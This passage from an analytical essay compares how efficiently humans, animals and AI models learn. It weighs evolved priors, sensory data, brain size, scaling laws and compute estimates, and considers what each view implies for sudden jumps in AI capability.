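As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved only once. The last step may have been very hard, or the first species to take it may prevent others from following, since humans have driven many animals extinct and occupy the niche that another toolmaker would need. In his slides, Shulman lists three explanations that fit the animal evidence. Intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve at every step, there may be a hard step between crows or monkeys and humans, or the common ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

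Timing helps somewhat in choosing between them. A "hard step" here means one that would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compared such steps to locks that a person must open one after another, by trial and error, within an hour. If we look only at the people who succeed, even a lock that normally takes a million years will have taken them a fraction of the hour. The time left at the end will be about as long as they spent on the average hard lock.

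About four-fifths of Earth's habitable period has passed, and roughly 1.1 billion years remain. If intelligence required seven hard steps, the chance of completing them this early would be 0.8⁷, or 21 percent. With 20 steps, it would be about 1 percent. Because hard steps are separated by long intervals, more than one is unlikely to have occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. This counts against a long series of improbable inventions in human ancestors, although one very improbable invention remains possible.

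### Why people learn from so little data

The evolutionary argument concerns whether human-level AI is attainable at all. Since 2025, researchers have argued more about sample efficiency, or how much data a system needs to learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), somewhere between 100,000 and a million times as much data.

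Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads SSI, doubts that evolved priors explain why people generalize better than AI models. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He accepts that people may owe much of their skill at seeing, hearing and moving to evolution, since their ancestors needed these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, which their ancestors didn't need. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better way of learning in general, rather than a complicated prior.

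Sutskever does give evolution one important role. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions act partly as a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A learner with a good value function can drop a bad plan before it fails. He thinks human emotions are fairly simple, which helps them stay useful in a world very different from the one where they evolved. If so, they would be a broad prior that many kinds of learning share.

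Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving research, gives evolution more credit. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it cannot have learned by trial and error. He calls pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, "crappy evolution" because it gives the model the kind of starting knowledge and skills that an animal inherits. By this reasoning, comparing an untrained network with a person is unfair, because the person already has what evolution provided before birth.

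Patel replies that the genome is too small for this. He puts it at three gigabytes, whereas the largest models take up terabytes. At two bits per letter, the human genome is nearer 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. Like Zador, he infers that the genome cannot specify a finished set of connections, and he thinks evolution found good settings and goals for a learner instead. Karpathy agrees that the genome must hold some highly compressed form of learning algorithm. But although a small genome can list fewer details, its priors can still be useful, as the waves of activity in the retina illustrate.

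Patel also argues that if pretraining stands in for evolution, a pretrained model should learn a new skill about as quickly as a person. A trained programmer does not need 100 teachers to learn another programming language, but companies still pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have. This inefficiency is harder to attribute to the network's lack of priors before training.

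### Priors, senses and brain size as explanations

Experiments support part of Karpathy's case. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that its objects no longer looked like keys, ladders or monsters. When they masked the main visual cues all at once, people took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under two. A program that learned through curiosity was largely unaffected by losing most of these cues, because it had never used them. People seemed to learn the original game quickly partly because they already knew what most of it meant.

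That knowledge may come from childhood as well as evolution, and children learn from much more than words. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that one human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. If the second eye adds 20 percent, a child who has been awake for 200 million seconds by the age of 12 has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or one-fifteenth as much.

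Patel and Byrnes both answer that people who are blind from birth are about as intelligent as everyone else, which would be strange if most of our intelligence came from what we see. This is a good reason to doubt that the quantity of sensory data explains the gap, but it doesn't rule out touch, hearing and movement as sources of the same basic knowledge about objects and causes.

Brain size is another possible explanation. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, and a human brain has 100 trillion or more connections, against perhaps 5 to 10 trillion adjustable numbers in a leading model. A standard formula for a language model's error, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, shows how much this could help:

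error = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

N is the size of the network, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no amount of either can remove. In a well-balanced model, the size and data terms are about equal. An infinitely large network would remove the size term, so the data term could double without raising the total error. With b at about 0.3, the data could then shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. As Patel argues, a factor of 10 is far too small to explain a gap of 100,000 or more. The formula describes only current kinds of network, though, so a different kind could benefit more from its size.

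Byrnes thinks that the cortex learns from scratch and that human-level AI mainly needs a better learning algorithm. He guesses that a single consumer graphics processor could run and even train a human-level AI. Critics answer that known methods already save data but use more computing. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that plans using its own learned model of a game, scored above the human average on Atari games after about two hours of play. It beat people at 15 of 26 games but failed badly at some that require patient exploration, such as *Private Eye*, where it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for people.

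Curiosity may explain some of those failures. An animal with a drive to explore will find distant rewards that a program without one never reaches, and earlier programs with artificial curiosity did much better at such games. But critics of Byrnes's estimate add that evolution found its drives through a search that lasted hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as one trial. Engineers who want the same drives must design them, learn them from data, or run a search of their own. Curiosity may be simple enough to rediscover easily, but the finer details of what a social animal finds rewarding may be harder to rediscover.

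### What birds and octopuses add to the dispute

Birds are evidence against brain size as the main explanation. No songbird in the 2016 counts had more than 2.17 billion neurons. If each neuron has a thousand connections, the minimum Zador used for the human brain, the total is about 2 trillion, fewer than the 5 trillion parameters Patel attributes to a leading model. With ten thousand connections each, it would be about 20 trillion. A connection and a parameter are not equivalent, but corvids can evidently learn flexibly without a brain vastly larger than today's networks.

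A version of Sutskever's argument about mathematics also applies to ravens. Wild ravens don't trade bottle caps with people, yet Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens learned to do it in 35 practice trades. Lind's simulation reproduced this with an ordinary learning rule, which favours a compact general algorithm over a large set of special priors. But his simulation started with only a few objects and actions, whereas real ravens need priors or earlier experience to narrow the possibilities.

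Animals learn efficiently only in some tasks. A rat can learn to avoid a taste after one illness, but Balakhonov and Rose's crows needed about ten months of training on coloured squares. We would expect animals to learn faster about food than about a computer screen if fast learning depended largely on evolved priors. However, the two tasks also differ in difficulty, so the contrast is suggestive at best. A better comparison would hold difficulty constant and vary only how closely the task resembled the animal's natural life.

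Octopuses are a useful comparison because they lack the long childhood that might explain why humans learn so efficiently. In Bidel and colleagues' model, an octopus needs only about ten trials to stop attacking a target, but overriding this innate tendency is a much smaller problem than learning a language. The result is good evidence that a simple circuit with a built-in prior can learn quickly, but weak evidence that octopuses are efficient general learners.

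The fairest comparison so far is between chicks and vision transformers. Much of the apparent gap between them disappeared once the network learned from a copy of the chicks' surroundings, although it went over the same images many times. Nobody has yet given a network a young crow's experience and tested the network and the crow on tool use or memory, so we don't know whether the gap would shrink there too.

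### AI at the end of 2026

AI models have become very capable despite learning inefficiently. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the testing organisation METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Such models do long expert work after training on far more data than any person could read. Machines can therefore reach this level, but it remains unclear how little experience they would need to do so.

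The computing involved is also far below what Shulman and Bostrom calculated for repeating evolution. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, with about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. Their inputs seem to give a minimum nearer 10³⁴, but even 10³¹ operations per second comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ operations over the year.

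By comparison, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations in total. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that this total includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kaplan's statement doesn't cover every model, so the largest may have used more. Even so, the low estimate for evolution is about three trillion times larger than 10²⁶, and the high estimate is about 3 × 10²⁵ times larger.

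Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to need less computation than evolution, because most natural selection acts on immune systems, body size and other traits unrelated to intelligence. They thought the reduction might be 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but could not tell which. The models of 2026 needed at least 12 orders of magnitude less computation than their estimate, though this reduction did not come from a faster way to evolve a brain.

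These models learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved and who drew on thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. A model that imitates them gets the results of that evolution and learning without repeating either. The comparison therefore shows that reaching expert ability takes little computing once human writing exists, but not how much it would take to find an efficient learner in a world without people to copy. The figure for one model also excludes the computing used for the experiments and abandoned designs that led to it.

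Patel and Kaplan also explain recent progress differently. Patel credits more and better data, and notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks rivals can copy data from a public model far more easily than its training methods. Kaplan thinks better algorithms account for most of the recent progress. They could both be partly right, because an algorithm can get more from each unit of computing without getting more from each training example.

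### What each position implies for a sudden breakthrough

Progress in AI can speed up abruptly. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to the results. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These figures measure how well a model predicts text, not how much data it needed. The acceleration could have come from better sample efficiency, more computing power or better training data.

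If the many-routes view is right, an efficient learner needs only a few broad priors, and many designs will work. A small team could then find one and immediately run it on the large computers that already exist, which could produce a sudden jump in capability. But if good designs are common, it is surprising that thousands of researchers have not already found one that learns as efficiently as a crow. Perhaps they have found a workable route and sample efficiency will improve gradually as networks grow, although by the standard formula, size alone improves it only about 10-fold. Rivals would also probably find an equivalent design soon after any breakthrough, since birds and mammals independently evolved equivalent sensory circuits.

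A sudden breakthrough is less likely if general learning needs costly built-in priors. Engineers would have to supply priors for vision, movement, social life and much else, and each would mainly help in its own area. Progress would look like what Patel describes, with companies paying experts to teach one skill at a time. Unlike evolution, which cannot pass a crow's priors to an octopus, a company can copy a trained network into thousands of machines in a day, so priors that were expensive to find would be almost free to reuse. Pretraining on human text may already supply many of them.

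The inheritance view allows either outcome, depending on whether AI already has the part that was hard to evolve. If that part was associative learning guided by reward, we should expect no great jump from it, because engineers have already used close relatives of Lind's learning rule for decades. If it was some unrecognised feature of neurons or their connections, discovering it could improve learning in every area at once. The description of that feature might be short, since it has to fit in a genome, but even a short program can take a very long time to find. We can't estimate that time from animals, because every lineage we can compare inherited the result.
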